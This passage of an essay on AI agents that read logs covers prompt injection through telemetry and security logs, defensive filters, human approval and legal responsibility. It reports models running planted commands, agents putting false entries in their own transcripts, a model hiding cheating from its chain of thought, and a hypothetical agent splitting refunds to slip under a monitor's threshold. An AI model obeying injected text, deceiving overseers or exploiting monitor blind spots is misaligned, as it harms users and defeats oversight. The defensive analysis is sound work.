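The agents often added correct details about the system, such as the exact version of a program, to the false diagnosis. These details could make the advice more convincing to an engineer who has to approve it.

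The researchers then built a filter. Before the agent starts work, the filter finds the telemetry fields that outsiders can write to. While the agent runs, it replaces the content of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with the filter, and it caused no practical loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

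Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could fail if the initial search misses a field or if a log has no regular structure. The filter also does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools.

The filter suits operations agents because they can usually diagnose a fault without reading users' text, but it would suit many monitoring agents less well. To judge whether the lamp refund was justified, a monitoring agent has to read the customer's email, which the filter would remove. Such an agent needs other protection, mainly strict limits on what it can do after reading.

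A test of eight models in April 2026 supports limiting what agents can do. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs, gave each model tools for running commands, and intercepted the commands the models issued. When the instructions allowed repairs, a model's first dangerous command was the planted one in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the models were told not to carry out repairs, the rate was zero or nearly zero for seven of them, but Llama still followed the planted command in 30% of trials.

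Models sometimes followed an attack they had recognised. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of trials but still ran the planted command in 8.8%. Llama also tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs that engineers had already made. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

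Shah recommends giving debugging agents read-only tools and requiring a person to approve any change. For agents that can make changes, Surapani and colleagues similarly propose requiring fresh authorisation before an agent writes anything in a session where it has already read untrusted text.

An agent with read-only access can't make harmful changes, but it can still mislead people. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave artificial security logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated model with no tools, and had it classify attacks, summarise them or recommend a response. Text planted in the logs succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average with no defence and in 11.8% with the strongest one. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and misleading ones often left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless.

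An 11.8% success rate is still high because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in six would be about 53%. The citations that Dubois and colleagues recommend for flags would therefore also be useful for reassuring conclusions.

### Should an agent read its own record?

An agent on a long task may forget what it was told, because its software often condenses earlier text to make room for more. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which condensing kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If a shop's agent forgot that refunds above €50 require a photograph, it could reread its original instructions.

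Agents can also learn from past runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes how traces of completed work become memories that an agent uses later. For example, an agent that once mislabelled a field could find the resulting error in its traces and avoid mislabelling the field again.

The main objection is that the record may also reveal how overseers monitor the agent. If it shows that the monitor flags refunds above €80 but never checks several smaller ones to the same person, an agent that wanted to avoid detection could split a large refund into smaller ones. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by comparing agents that can read their monitoring records with otherwise identical agents that can't.

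Two related cases still make the worry credible, though they don't show how often an agent would use its record in this way. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected an automated check for cheating worked out how to put false entries in their own transcripts, although no such check existed. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that a model penalised in training for writing about cheating in its chain of thought often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, although that model was responding to training rather than reading a log.

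Agents can also behave better when they know what is being checked, as they did when Hsu and Arnesen told them the true purpose of the test. It therefore makes sense to tell an agent the rules it must follow, such as a €100 limit on refunds. But telling it which violations a scanner tends to miss would do very little to help it comply and could help it cheat.

Researchers have better evidence for a different danger, that an agent may trust a stranger's text more once the text is part of the agent's own history. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48 of them, the software that merged memories kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how it could be used. Labelling each memory with its source's authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

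False success rates could mislead an agent. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software by its past success rate. An attacker falsifies the telemetry so that a malicious program appears reliable, and the agent recommends it to other users. The paper suggests checking whether one customer or source supplies most of the results.

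*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* keeps all logs where the monitored agents cannot reach them. That is the safest choice for the overseer's copy, but an agent could still read its own history if its software kept two records: a working history that the agent can search, and a separate audit log with the monitor's scores and alerts. This would reduce the risk of the agent learning about the monitor but not remove it, because the agent could still learn something from the actions the monitor blocks.

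### Who answers for a disclosure to an AI?

An AI agent cannot be fined or sued, so responsibility has to rest with the people and organisations around it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains, for example, that under the EU AI Act a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model remains responsible for making the system comply.

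Responsibility for access to logs could rest with whoever controls each step. If a shop's gateway sends a customer's AI assistant another customer's email, the shop should answer for it, because it controls the filter. If the assistant receives the right record and then publishes it, the company that runs the assistant should probably answer for that, unless the customer told it to publish. Responsibility is harder to assign when a stranger's text tricks the assistant into leaking the record. The company could have limited where the assistant sends data, and the shop could have removed the text, so they may share the blame.

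Assigning responsibility requires knowing who was behind the agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping their records consistent across organisations. It also recommends that developers give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them.

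Even a complete record of a person's approval does not show who is legally responsible, according to Zhao and colleagues. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a visible record can become a substitute for responsibility if nobody can question the organisation behind it.

### Could a regulator send an AI?

A regulator has a reason to use an AI agent, since the AI Office has too few staff to read millions of transcripts. The AI Act does not appear to specify whether an AI system may request logs on an authority's behalf or read them.

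Letting an agent read logs that an official has lawfully obtained is easier to justify than letting it decide which further records to demand, because in the first case the official remains in charge. A company should be able to dispute the authority's reasons for a request with a person who can withdraw it.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for transactions that checks an agent's authority against the same up-to-date record that an organisation uses for its human delegates. A regulator could adapt this for inspections by listing each agent in its register of inspectors, with its permitted tasks, an expiry date and a named official who answers for it. The company could then check the agent's authority much as it would check an inspector's identity card.

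The regulator's duty of confidentiality also limits its choice of model. If the AI Office used a rented Anthropic model to inspect OpenAI's logs, it would be sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

A company under investigation also has more control over its logs than a stranger does, and could plant text to mislead the regulator's agent. An official should therefore check the original entries before finding that a company broke the law, and read a random sample before clearing it. The agent's inspection would be direct access if it searched the original logs itself, and hybrid access if the company ran its queries.

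### When a person must approve

A person can approve a narrow, read-only grant once and let an operations agent work within it. Requiring approval for every query would be impractical, because the agent may make dozens in a few minutes and an engineer would probably stop reading them.

The agent should need separate approval for anything beyond reading the logs for the agreed purpose. This includes changing a live system, altering which logs the company keeps, sending users' text outside the organisation, and using the records for another purpose. A person should also decide whether the agent may access especially sensitive text, such as medical conversations, even if the agent will only read it.

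A click on "yes" in the agent's own chat window is not enough to authorize a log query, as in Zhao and colleagues' email example. The IETF working group's draft likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Recording the approval outside that window and tying it to the exact action would prevent an agent from getting approval for one query and running another.

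The person also needs to see the relevant log entries and who wrote them. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, an engineer who read only the agent's report would have seen a plausible diagnosis with accurate technical details. With the original entry, the engineer could have seen that the suggested repair came from text an outsider had submitted.
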